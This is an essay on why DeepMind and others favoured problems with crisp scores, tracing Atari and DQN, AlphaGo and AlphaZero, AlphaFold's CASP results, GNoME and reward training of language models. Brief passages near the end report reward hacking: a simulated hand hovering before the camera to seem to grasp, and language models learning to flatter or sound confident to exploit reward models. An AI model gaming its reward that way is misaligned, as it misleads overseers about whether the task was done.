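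Hassabis has given much the same reason ever since. Fortune (2016) quoted him as saying that the aim was "not just to beat games". The company was interested in games only as a testbed, where researchers could try out ideas for algorithms and see how far they scaled. Part of the reasoning predates the company and comes from Legg.

### Intelligence as a sum of rewards

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter tried to define intelligence in a way that would apply to a person, a dog or a program. They condensed many earlier definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions.

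A tester has to convey the goal to the agent. An agent with one built-in goal would be fit for only one task, and explaining the goal in words would rule out dogs and most programs. Legg and Hutter therefore used rewards, as animal trainers do. The agent regularly receives a reward and tries to collect as much as possible. In one of their examples, somebody tosses two 50-cent coins, and a player who correctly guesses the number of heads keeps both. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so always guessing "one" earns 50 cents a round on average. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

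Their formula adds up how well the agent does everywhere:

intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment. Legg and Hutter cap this total at 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. Each simple environment therefore counts for far more than each complicated one, though there are many more complicated ones.

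Nobody can calculate this sum, because it has infinitely many terms and no general method exists for finding the shortest program. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) states that the definition is only theoretical and can't be used directly on real agents. To test a real program, researchers have to choose a limited set of environments that each produce a reward.

Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, proposed filling that set with games. A game already has a score, often a fine-grained one, so even a poor player's progress can be measured. Games are also cheap and fast. A version of Super Mario Bros that researchers used for competitions could run a couple of hundred games a second. Physical robots are slow and expensive, and Schaul and colleagues thought that neither robotics nor natural language came with a natural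 reward. They said that progress in chess had not carried over to real-world problems, as people had once hoped, and they proposed testing a program on many games instead of one.

Legg and Hutter remark that seemingly any game, problem or test fits their framework. That's formally true, but someone has to choose the rewards, and people would disagree about what to reward in something like policy advice. In a video game, the designer has already decided how to score the player.

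### The Atari games

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) gave researchers a large supply of scored environments. These were games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 console with more than 500 titles, run on an emulator, a program that imitates the console. At each step, a learning program receives the 160-by-210-pixel screen and chooses one of 18 joystick actions. The reward is usually the change in the score. If shooting an alien takes the score from 40 to 50, the program receives a reward of 10.

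Bellemare and colleagues wanted games that were varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to resemble problems a program might meet in practice, and made by somebody else. The last condition matters because researchers who design their own tests may unintentionally favour their own methods, whereas Atari's programmers designed their games to entertain teenagers.

The emulator could also run about a hundred times faster than the console, at up to 6,000 frames a second. A training run in the 2012 experiments consisted of 5,000 games of up to five minutes each, which could take more than 17 days on a real console. The emulator could produce the same frames in just over four hours, not counting the learning program's own computing time.

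The team tuned its methods on five games and then tested them on 50 others chosen at random. One method, which tried to pick out objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five and much worse on the rest. In a few games, including Tennis, the best of the simple strategies was essentially not to play. A program that never starts a point in Tennis never loses one, so it could do fairly well without playing, even though the score is crisp.

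DeepMind's program for these games was the deep Q-network, or DQN. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) reported that an early version got the best results up to then in six of seven games. The version DeepMind published in *Nature* in February 2015 played 49 games.

DQN is a neural network that takes in the screen and estimates, for each possible action, how many points will follow. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries a random one. It learns from the score by comparing its estimate with the points it received plus those it now predicts from the next screen, and adjusting the network to shrink the difference. It also stores past moments and keeps training on random samples of them in the same way.

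Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, report that DQN did better than earlier learning methods in 43 of the 49 games, and that in more than half it reached over 75 per cent of the level of a professional games tester. In Breakout, where the player uses a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, DQN learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball bounced behind it. DQN used the same design and settings for every game, but learned each game separately.

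The percentages are human-normalised scores, with random play at 0 and the tester at 100 per cent. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), another DeepMind paper, lists the raw scores. In Breakout, random play scored 1.7, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2:

100 × (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7) = 100 × 399.5 / 30.1 ≈ 1,327 per cent

In Montezuma's Revenge, where an explorer collects keys in an underground maze, the tester scored about 4,367 points. DQN and random play both scored 0, so DQN's result was 0 per cent. The average for the two games, about 664 per cent, describes neither result well.

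DQN's highest percentage, about 2,539 in Video Pinball, is largely due to the tester's low score. Random play scored 16,257 and the tester only about 1,040 more, and the formula divides by that small difference, which produces a huge percentage. In a second test in the same paper, each game began from a position that a human player had reached. The tester then did worse than random play at Video Pinball, which made the percentage meaningless. DQN's result in Zaxxon, a shooting game, fell from 54 per cent to about 4, which suggests that some of what it had learned worked only from the usual starting point.

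So researchers could accept two programs' scores and still dispute how the programs compared. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) showed that they had come to evaluate their programs on these games in many different ways. By then two of the environment's four creators, Joel Veness and Michael Bowling, had positions at DeepMind.

Montezuma's Revenge also showed that a score can be clear and still be of little use for learning. A player may need hundreds of actions to earn the first points, and until then a program that learns only from the score has nothing to learn from. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, added a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Their program learned 32 ways of playing, which gave different weight to novelty and to later rewards, and used the real score to choose among them. Agent57 was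 the first program to beat the human baseline in all 57 games of the enlarged set. The researchers accept that the baseline may understate what people can do, and the world records showed that it does so by a wide margin.

### Where AlphaGo used the result

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, had been working on Go since about 2003, before DeepMind existed. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *David Silver*, he recalls that when a million-dollar prize for beating a professional expired in 2000, the strongest program had just lost to a nine-year-old who gave it nine free moves. Strong players can look at the board and sense who is ahead, but nobody knew how to write that judgement into a formula, as Shannon had done for chess with his weights for queens and pawns. Silver wanted a program to learn this judgement "just from the outcome" of its own games.

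*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo did this, with some help from people. A neural network was first trained on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human player's next move. It was right 57 per cent of the time on positions it had not seen. This stage did not require information about who won the games.

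A copy of that network then played against earlier versions of itself. It received no reward until the end of each game, when it got +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Training made the moves it had played slightly more likely after a win and slightly less likely after a loss. A winner plays some bad moves too, but over many games the good ones turn up more often on the winning side. The retrained network beat the original imitator in more than 80 per cent of their games.

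Another network, the value network, learned to predict the winner from a position. It too needed games with known results, because training moved each prediction towards the actual result. The researchers first trained it on complete human games. Successive positions in a game look much alike and share a single result, so the network memorised the games, and its average squared error was 0.37 on new positions against 0.19 on those it had trained on. They then generated 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play, and the errors were almost equal, at 0.234 on new positions and 0.226 on training positions. No organisation could have hired experts to judge 30 million games, but a computer could apply the rules of Go to decide them all with little computation.

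During a match, AlphaGo searched ahead from the current position. It scored the positions it reached by combining the value network's prediction with the result of a quick game played from there to the end, so the search again used the win-or-loss signal.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016 it played Lee Sedol in Seoul. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, calls Lee the best player of the previous decade. AlphaGo won 4–1 (British Go Association, *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, 2016), losing only the fourth game.

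### AlphaZero, with nothing but the rules

AlphaZero used no human games, so it had to learn entirely from the results of games it played against itself. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied the same method to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

1. A neural network, which starts with random settings, looks at a position. It gives each possible move a probability, p, and estimates the result as a number, v, between −1 and +1.
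2. The program searches ahead, favouring moves with a high probability and a high estimated result. How often it explored each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which are usually better than the network's first guess.
3. It picks moves for both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules give the result, z: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win.
4. Training adjusts the network to reduce its errors, and the adjusted network plays the next games.

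The quantity that training reduces is

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + a small penalty for large parameters

The first term measures how wrong the predicted result was. If the network estimated +0.2 for a player who went on to lose, the term is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44. An estimate of −0.8 would have made the term only 0.04. The middle term shrinks as the network's first guesses about moves get closer to the search's output.

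Without z, the first term would have no result to compare with the estimate. The middle term couldn't make up for this. It trains the network to copy the search, but the search favors moves that lead to high estimates, and those estimates would still be random, so the network would learn nothing useful.

In chess, AlphaZero overtook the champion program Stockfish after four hours of training, though DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the training games. In a 100-game match it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It beat the shogi champion Elmo by 90 wins to 8, with two draws. In Go it won 60–40 against a three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor that had also learned without human games. The chess margin may partly reflect the match conditions, since the programs ran on different kinds of hardware and had a fixed minute per move.

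AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. AlphaZero made up the difference by concentrating on promising lines, as Shannon had hoped a program would. Programmers had given up that kind of search in the 1970s because of tournament results, but AlphaZero's match against Stockfish was now the best evidence for it. This makes McCarthy's complaint about racing fruit flies look a little weaker, though reviving the idea took four decades, work on Go and much faster computers.

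### Hassabis's three criteria

In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, a conversation with James Manyika in the journal *Daedalus*, Hassabis explains how DeepMind picks its problems (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). He looks for three things when deciding whether a problem suits today's AI techniques.

- The problem can be described as a search through a huge space of combinations, perhaps one far too large to try exhaustively. Go has about 10^170 possible positions.
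- There is enough data to learn a model of that space, or a simulator that can generate more. Ideally there are both.
- There is a clear objective to maximise or minimise. In a game this is winning or the score. In a natural system it might be the free energy, a physical quantity that tends towards a minimum.

Hassabis also wants problems whose solution would have a huge impact. He compares knowledge to a tree in which solving a few "root node problems" opens up whole new branches of research, and gives protein folding as an example. He mentions fusion, weather, materials design and fundamental mathematics as well.

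Go meets the three criteria about as well as any problem could, since its rules serve as both the simulator and the objective. But it fails the impact requirement, because better Go play has little practical benefit. The full list therefore describes DeepMind's later scientific projects better than its first ones. Hassabis was also speaking ten years after AlphaGo's victory and may have drawn the criteria partly from what had worked.

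These criteria are still unusually direct evidence of how a leading laboratory selects its problems. A problem without a clear objective doesn't qualify for these techniques, even if it is enormously important. Hassabis adds that a lot of problems fit. That may well be true, but the criteria also predict which problems the company will pass over.

The need for data or a simulator matters just as much. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, Hassabis describes AlphaGo and AlphaZero as optimisation programs that people can give a goal, "whether that's efficacy with a drug or winning a game". Both goals are clear, but a computer can finish a game of Go in moments, while a drug trial takes years. AlphaZero's method would therefore not work for drugs without a good enough simulator of their effects.

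### Cheap, famous and familiar

Fast simulation was probably DeepMind's most important practical reason for choosing games. Acumen, a South African business magazine, reports that DeepMind chose them as a versatile and rapid way to test algorithms. AlphaGo's value network needed 30 million separate games. A company that had begun with robots might have waited years for as many trials, even if it could score each one without dispute.

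Games also brought publicity. Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014, reported that tens of millions of people in China watched the Lee Sedol match live and that sales of Go boards surged in Korea. DeepMind had arranged live video and English commentary, so it certainly wanted an audience, but that doesn't show that it took up Go to get one. The two motives are hard to separate, because the undisputed result used to train a program also impresses the public, since even viewers who know nothing about neural networks can understand that Lee resigned.

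Hassabis also had a long history with games. He was a child chess prodigy and, according to O'Reilly's *Chapter 8. DEMIS HASSABIS*, was designing video games professionally at 16. He helped design and program the hit game Theme Park and later led the AI work on another hit, Black & White, before taking a doctorate in neuroscience. Fast Company Middle East connects DeepMind's early work to a program he wrote as a boy to play the board game Othello. Silver, too, had programmed games for five years before he began his doctorate on Go.

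This background isn't needed to explain why DeepMind chose games, though it must have made the choice easier and it gave the company people who knew how to build and judge game-playing programs. The researchers in Alberta who built the Atari environment, and Schaul and colleagues at institutes in Switzerland and Denmark, chose games for unrelated reasons. If Hassabis's love of chess had decided the matter, DeepMind would presumably have started with chess. It took up Go before chess because IBM had already beaten the world chess champion with conventional methods.

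### Do games leave out the hard part?

Many people have objected that a game leaves out most of what makes the world difficult. In Go, both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can start again any number of times. A manager, a doctor or a diplomat has none of these advantages, and often can't tell afterwards whether a decision was right.

Hassabis's usual reply is that the company never meant to stop at games. "Games are just our training domain", he told the writer Martin Ford, and the purpose was to build general algorithms for real-world problems. DeepMind also made the games harder in ways that answered part of the objection. After Go, Hassabis named the strategy game StarCraft as a possible next challenge because its players have to act on partial information. Schaul and colleagues had similarly argued that a tester who thinks a program needs a body can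 add a three-dimensional game world in which it has to see and move around.

The reply is convincing about the learning method. DQN learned 49 games with the same settings, and AlphaZero learned three with almost none of the special adjustments that earlier chess programs needed. The trained programs were much less general. DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, and the copy that had mastered chess couldn't play Go. Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that Kasparov would still be formidable if somebody changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless without a lot of human help. AlphaZero would need far less help, but its makers would still have to give it the new rules and train it again.

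Success at a second and third game is also weak evidence about problems that have no score, because every game in these experiments had one. Google DeepMind (2026) conceded this in August, writing that its earlier systems could master any game "given a clear objective and enough training", but that the real world has no "scores and rule books". Its newer program SIMA, which acts in many game worlds, is meant to interact with them as a person would instead of aiming for a high score.

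Hassabis makes a related concession about how to recognise artificial general intelligence. He told Manyika that finding a great new strategy in Go, as AlphaGo did, would not be enough. He would want to know whether a system could invent a game as elegant as Go, and people would have to judge its elegance.

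## Why did protein folding come next?

DeepMind began working on protein structure prediction around 2016, the year AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. This scientific problem already had a scoring system that had been in use for more than twenty years.

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, often several hundred. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The order of the amino acids is fairly easy to find, because a gene encodes it, but the shape is hard to determine. Laboratories use X-rays, magnetic resonance or electron microscopes, and according to DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) a single structure can take years and equipment worth millions of dollars. At that time, public databases held about 180 million protein sequences and about 170,000 structures, roughly one for every thousand sequences.

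In his 1972 Nobel lecture, the biochemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that a protein's amino acid sequence alone should determine its shape, because the chain settles where its free energy is lowest. If he was right, a program could in principle work out the shape from the sequence. Judging the result also wouldn't depend on anyone's opinion, because once a laboratory had measured where the atoms were, anybody could calculate how far off a prediction was.

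### A blind test every two years

Before the 1990s, researchers usually tested prediction methods on structures that laboratories had already published. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* points out that even careful researchers risked biasing their predictions towards the known result. In 1994 John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, to prevent this.

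The organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures they are about to solve, or have solved but not yet published. The organisers send the sequences to the competing teams, who usually have three weeks to return up to five predictions for each protein. Automatic programs, called servers, get 72 hours. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory structures without knowing which team made each one. The organisers then publish all the predictions and hold a conference, where the successful teams explain their methods.

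*Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), the organisers' overview of the 2020 round, reports more than 67,000 predictions from 97 research groups. Another 39 groups supplied the structures to be predicted. Like DARPA's speech tests, CASP has a neutral scorer and withholds the answers. NIST had to keep its transcripts secret, but some of CASP's structures hadn't been determined yet when the teams received the questions.

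### How to score a shape

CASP's main score is the global distance test, or GDT. The scorer lays the predicted chain over the measured one and checks the position of one carbon atom in each residue. Distances are in ångströms (Å), and an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, somewhat less than the width of an atom. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* gives the formula:

GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

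P1, P2, P4 and P8 are the percentages of residues placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their correct positions. If a program places 140 of a protein's 200 residues within 1 Å, 170 within 2 Å, 190 within 4 Å and all 200 within 8 Å, the percentages are 70, 85, 95 and 100, and the score is their average, 87.5. A residue that is 3 Å out counts towards the 4 Å and 8 Å percentages, so the program gets partial credit for a near miss.

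The organisers could have used root-mean-square error, as Netflix did, but a single large mistake can raise it sharply. If a program places 99 of 100 residues perfectly and puts the last one, at a loose end of the chain, 30 Å from its true position, the root-mean-square error is √(900/100), or 3 Å. The prediction would look mediocre by that measure, while its GDT score would be 99.

People still had to choose the four distances. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* describes a stricter version of the score that uses 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. If the program in the first example had 40 per cent of its residues within 0.5 Å, its strict score would be (40 + 70 + 85 + 95)/4, or 72.5.

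According to *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, an overview of the 2018 round by Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019), a random prediction typically scores between 20 and 30. Above about 50 the overall fold is usually right, and above about 75 many of the fine details are too. Moult considers a score of around 90 roughly as good as a laboratory result. Nobody expects 100, because the laboratory structures contain errors too.

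### DeepMind's two entries

Scores started very low, rose quickly in the first few rounds, and then improved little for years. *Starting at Go* recounts that by around 2010 researchers were turning from calculating the physics directly to using statistics about evolution, because it had become clear that direct calculation would not reach atomic accuracy.

When two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one tends to accompany a mutation in the other. A program can therefore compare many related proteins to guess which residues touch, even if they are far apart along the chain. For years only about 20 per cent of the best methods' most confident guesses were right. The figure reached 47 per cent in 2016, thanks to better statistics, and 70 per cent in 2018, when several teams used deep neural networks.

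DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018 and had the most accurate results overall. In that round, the best predictions for the hardest proteins, those with no recognisable relative among the known structures, rose above 60 on the GDT scale. This was a large advance, but DeepMind had built directly on the CASP community's methods, and by 2020 other teams had passed its 2018 level.

For CASP14 in 2020, DeepMind replaced the whole system. The new network, AlphaFold 2, predicted three-dimensional coordinates directly, whereas the old one predicted distances that a separate step turned into a shape. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14*, report a median score of 92.4. AlphaFold 2 scored above 90 on 58 of the 92 protein sections in the test and above 70 on 87 of them. Its median on the hardest group was 87.0. The assessors also rank teams by summing how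 many standard deviations each of their predictions scores above the average. DeepMind's total was 244.0, and the next team's was 90.8.

The assessors wondered whether there was a trick. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, written by some of them, describes an online meeting in August 2020, when they knew the team only as group 427. One assessor, Nick Grishin, said that "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". The meeting led Andrei Lupas, another assessor, and his colleagues to enter a receptor protein whose structure their own laboratory had been trying to solve for nearly ten years. Since nobody had solved the structure, it could not have been leaked beforehand. Lupas later told DeepMind that its predictions had allowed them to solve it. Against the finished structure, AlphaFold 2 scored around 80 and the next best groups around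 55.

The same suspicion has come up again with general-purpose AI models. Zheng (2026) found in *Dream-Folding-Bench* that coding agents predict structures reasonably well when they can search protein databases, and much less well when they can't. Ouyang argues in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that such models remember proteins from their training data. A good way to find out would be to test them on proteins with unpublished structures and no close published relatives.

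### Other people's data

By Hassabis's criteria, protein structure was a good problem, though not quite as good as Go. The search space is large enough, since Cyrus Levinthal estimated in 1969 that a typical protein could take 10^300 shapes, far more than the number of positions in Go. The problem is easier than this makes it look. Real proteins fold on their own, some within milliseconds, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues explain that the free energy falls as the chain folds, which guides it towards the right shape.

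The data was less clearly sufficient. Hassabis told Manyika that biologists had worked out about 150,000 structures over thirty to forty years, which was "just about enough". (His Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), puts the number at about 170,000.) If each structure had taken one person a year, the lower figure would represent 150,000 years of work. DeepMind got the structures free because scientists had deposited them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Self-play had given AlphaGo as many examples as it needed, but proteins had no equivalent because nobody had a simulator accurate enough to replace the laboratory.

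AlphaFold is also weaker on proteins for which the archives hold less useful data. *A practical guide to FAIR data management* names two such groups: proteins with no known relatives and highly variable ones such as antibodies.

RNA shows even more clearly how much the data mattered. It is a chemical relative of DNA that also folds into shapes, and CASP has tested predictions of those shapes since 2022, using GDT among other measures. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report the results of the 2024 round, which had 42 RNA targets, in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*. Where there was no related structure to copy from, nearly all the predictions were poor, and deep learning did no better than older methods. They think the main reason is probably the shortage of examples, since the Protein Data Bank released only 116 RNA-only structures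 in 2024. RNA may also be harder for other reasons, but the lack of a clear score can't explain the difference, because RNA had the same organisers and the same kind of blind test as proteins.

The third criterion is a clear objective. Hassabis gives free energy as the example for natural systems, and Anfinsen's proposal suggests a program that searches for the shape with the lowest energy. DeepMind instead trained AlphaFold 2 on known structures and used an energy calculation only at the end, to remove small faults such as overlapping atoms, which usually changed the shape very little. In practice, the objective was to match what laboratories had measured, and the Protein Data Bank supplied both the examples and the right answers.

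Protein structure prediction also had a large practical benefit, which Go lacked. DeepMind predicted structures for about 200 million proteins and put them in a free database. According to Hassabis's lecture, more than two million researchers in 190 countries have used AlphaFold. In 2024 he and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, as Scientific American reports.

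The archive was open to everyone, so none of this explains why DeepMind won and a university didn't. The CASP organisers mention DeepMind's unmatched expertise in deep learning and a team larger than most academic ones. They add that the other participants together probably had far more people and computing power, but divided among many small competing groups. They suggest that research funders reconsider how they encourage this division.

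### What a high GDT score leaves out

The CASP organisers declared the problem solved for single proteins with a definite shape. Some scientists objected that the classical folding problem also included how the chain folds, while GDT compares only the finished shapes. They also complained that AlphaFold 2 relies on the sequences of related proteins, which a real protein does not use when it folds.

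Kryshtafovych and colleagues replied that AlphaFold 2 sometimes succeeds with only a single sequence. They also doubted that a protein needs a special folding route, because biochemists have designed many new proteins that fold properly without planning a route. These are good answers if the goal is to predict the shape. But the group also acknowledged the worry that nobody knows what the network is doing, so the physics remains partly unexplained. In a few cases AlphaFold 2 correctly predicted the shape of the part of a protein that binds a zinc atom, even though the calculation included no zinc, so it had evidently learned something general, but not physics in the usual sense.

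Many proteins also move. One target in 2020 was LmrP, a protein that carries substances through a cell membrane and can face inwards or outwards. DeepMind's team expected both shapes to exist, but had no way to tell which one the laboratory had captured. All five of the program's first predictions showed nearly the same shape. The team changed the inputs until the program produced the other shape, and used its five permitted entries to cover both. This was sensible, but partly a way of coping with the scoring, since a biologist would want to know when and how LmrP switches between the two shapes.

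Hassabis describes each AlphaFold 2 prediction as a "static snapshot". In 2024, CASP included ten targets with more than one distinct shape. The assessors counted five partial successes, only one of which included an accurate prediction of a shape that was not already known.

Most proteins do their work by attaching to other molecules. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with each other and with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. On single proteins it scored only slightly better than AlphaFold 2 in that year's CASP, probably because most predictions were already as close to the laboratory structures as laboratory error allows. For groups of proteins, accuracy rose enormously in 2022 but only a little in 2024. Antibodies attached to their targets were still difficult to predict, and even the most successful team did badly on three of the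 eight cases.

CASP set two drug-related tasks in 2024. The first was to predict where a small molecule sits on a protein. The organisers ran AlphaFold 3 themselves for comparison, and it beat every team that entered, with a median error of just over 1 Å. Researchers usually count anything under 2.5 Å as a success, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that a chemist deciding what to make next would want 1 Å, and about half of the predictions met that standard. The proteins were also well-known drug targets, and the archive already held similar examples for many of the molecules.

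The other question was how strongly each molecule binds, and here the methods did badly. The assessors used Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of molecules and checks whether the prediction puts the stronger one first:

tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. The result was 0.42, which means about 71 of every 100 pairs were in the right order. The organisers then gave the teams the laboratory structures and had them try again, but the rankings didn't improve. So even a perfect GDT score would not have solved this problem. Binding is also only an early step, because a molecule that binds tightly to its target may still be poisonous or never reach the right part of the body, which only experiments and trials can determine.

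The next round of CASP finished in Rome in November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. Its system runs several prediction programs side by side and chooses among their results. The ranking is relative, so a team can come first on antibody complexes and still get many of them wrong.

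### Did AlphaFold beat anybody?

Unlike AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2 had no human champion to defeat, because biologists don't compete at predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. CASP's closest equivalent is the "human" category, for teams that may adjust their programs' predictions by hand. For much of the contest's history these teams did better than the automatic servers, but by 2024 the best single entry came from a server. DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 itself in the human category, with one researcher at a time checking its predictions and occasionally stepping in.

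The comparison with laboratories is more impressive, but it is uneven. A laboratory measures the protein, while a program has only the protein's sequence and data on other proteins. CASP also treats the laboratory's structure as ground truth, so a program can't outscore the laboratory even when the two differ and the program is right.

This happened in 2020. Predictions for one target, T1029, received some of the lowest scores of the round. When researchers went back to the laboratory's raw measurements, the best predictions fitted them better than the laboratory's own structure did. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* describes how AlphaFold 2's prediction then guided a new analysis of the data, which produced a better structure. The metric was crisp, but the structure used as the correct answer was wrong. Researchers could find the mistake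 because they had the raw measurements, and most benchmarks offer no such check.

### New materials without an answer key

DeepMind has also worked on problems where success was harder to score, such as the discovery of new materials, which Hassabis's Nobel lecture lists among the company's other science projects. In November 2023, DeepMind announced that a program called GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable.

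"Stable" had a fairly crisp meaning. A standard calculation estimates a crystal's energy, and researchers call the crystal stable if it has no lower-energy combination of other compounds to break down into. So GNoME, like AlphaFold, had a clear objective. But DeepMind had announced a discovery of materials, and the calculation couldn't show whether anyone could make a given crystal or would have any use for it.

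In 2024 Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, believable and useful all at once. Some contained scarce radioactive elements, which makes practical use unlikely. They preferred to call the results a list of proposed compounds rather than materials, because they reserved the word "material" for a compound that does something useful. They did think the method was promising.

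DeepMind replied that it stood by the paper's claims, and that other scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials. That is good evidence that many of the predictions were physically sound, but it doesn't show that the materials are useful, and a few hundred is a small part of 380,000. A test like CASP would have required everyone to agree on what counted as new and useful, and laboratories to then try to make a random sample of the crystals. The laboratory work would be slow and expensive, and chemists might never agree on the criteria.

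## Why did the preference survive the arrival of general-purpose language models?

A language model learns from a huge quantity of text without anyone choosing a task for it, and can then translate a letter, write a limerick or explain a tax form. The companies that build these models still put a great deal of effort into mathematics and programming, where problems have a right answer, mostly because of how they train a model after it has learned from the text.

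### Predicting the next word

The first stage of training, called pretraining, has a crisp metric of its own. The model receives a passage up to some point and gives a probability to every word that could come next (strictly, to every token, which is a word or part of one). The word that the writer actually used is the ground truth, and the penalty is

loss = −log(probability given to the word that came next)

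Suppose the passage is "The capital of France is" and the next word is "Paris". A model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22, using natural logarithms. If it gives "Paris" only 0.01, its loss is 4.6. Training lowers the average loss over trillions of words. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next word.

General-purpose models came from applying one simple score to far more data than anyone could label by hand, so they did not replace crisp scoring. But a model that predicts text well is not necessarily helpful. Given an exam question, it may continue with another exam question, because that is what usually follows on an exam paper. It may also repeat a mistaken belief if the belief is popular enough to make that a good prediction.

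### Learning a reward from people's choices

Companies dealt with this by using a method that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had introduced in 2017 for goals that are hard to write down. Paul Christiano and colleagues described it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip, but it is difficult to write a formula for a good backflip. So they showed a person pairs of short clips and asked which was better. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a number, r, that predicted these choices:

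probability that the person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(rB − rA))

This is the Elo formula from chess on a different scale. A clip whose number is 1 higher than the other clip's should win about 73 per cent of the time. The robot then trained to raise its number and learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

OpenAI later used the same approach on language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT, released later that year, was trained in a similar way. One of the field's greatest commercial successes therefore depended on a goal with no agreed set of right answers, which is a good reason not to exaggerate the preference for crisp problems.

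But a reward model only estimates what people like, and a system trained against it for long enough tends to exploit its mistakes. In 2017, a simulated hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. A language model can similarly learn to sound confident or to flatter. The human choices used to train the reward model are also noisy. In OpenAI's 2022 work, two people comparing the same answers agreed about 73 per cent of the time.

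### Rewards that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, an ordinary program can often compute the reward. For example, a model might be asked how many positive whole numbers below 1,000 are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 333 multiples of 3 and 199 multiples of 5, but 66 numbers are both, so the answer is 333 + 199 − 66, or 466. During training, a program could check whether the model's answer is 466 and reward it if so.

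1. The model receives the question, with an instruction to put its final answer in a marked place.
2. It writes eight attempts, each with its own working. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
3. A short program compares each final answer with 466. Two attempts are right and get a reward of 1. The other six get 0, including several that answered 532 because they counted the overlap twice.
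4. The average reward is 0.25, so the right attempts are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training makes the words of the right attempts more likely and, to a smaller extent, those of the wrong ones less likely.

For a programming exercise, the checker runs the model's code on a set of unit tests and gives a reward of 1 if it passes them all. This is a verifiable reward, and a computer can produce millions of them without human judgment. The check ignores how the model reached its answer, so an attempt at a maths problem gets full marks even if it reaches the right number through two mistakes that cancel out.

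If all eight attempts fail, the model learns nothing, because no attempt is better than the average. DQN had the same trouble in Montezuma's Revenge, where it never scored any points. A program that started with random settings would almost never write a correct solution to a mathematics problem, but a pretrained language model sometimes does. General-purpose models therefore made crisp rewards more useful than before, because these models were good enough to earn some.

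In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model called R1-Zero with automatic checks and no worked solutions. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. DeepSeek said it didn't use a learned reward model because a model in large-scale training may learn to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model takes extra computing. For general conversation, DeepSeek went back to learned preferences in the finished product, R1, because there was nothing to check the answers against.

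### Wei's law

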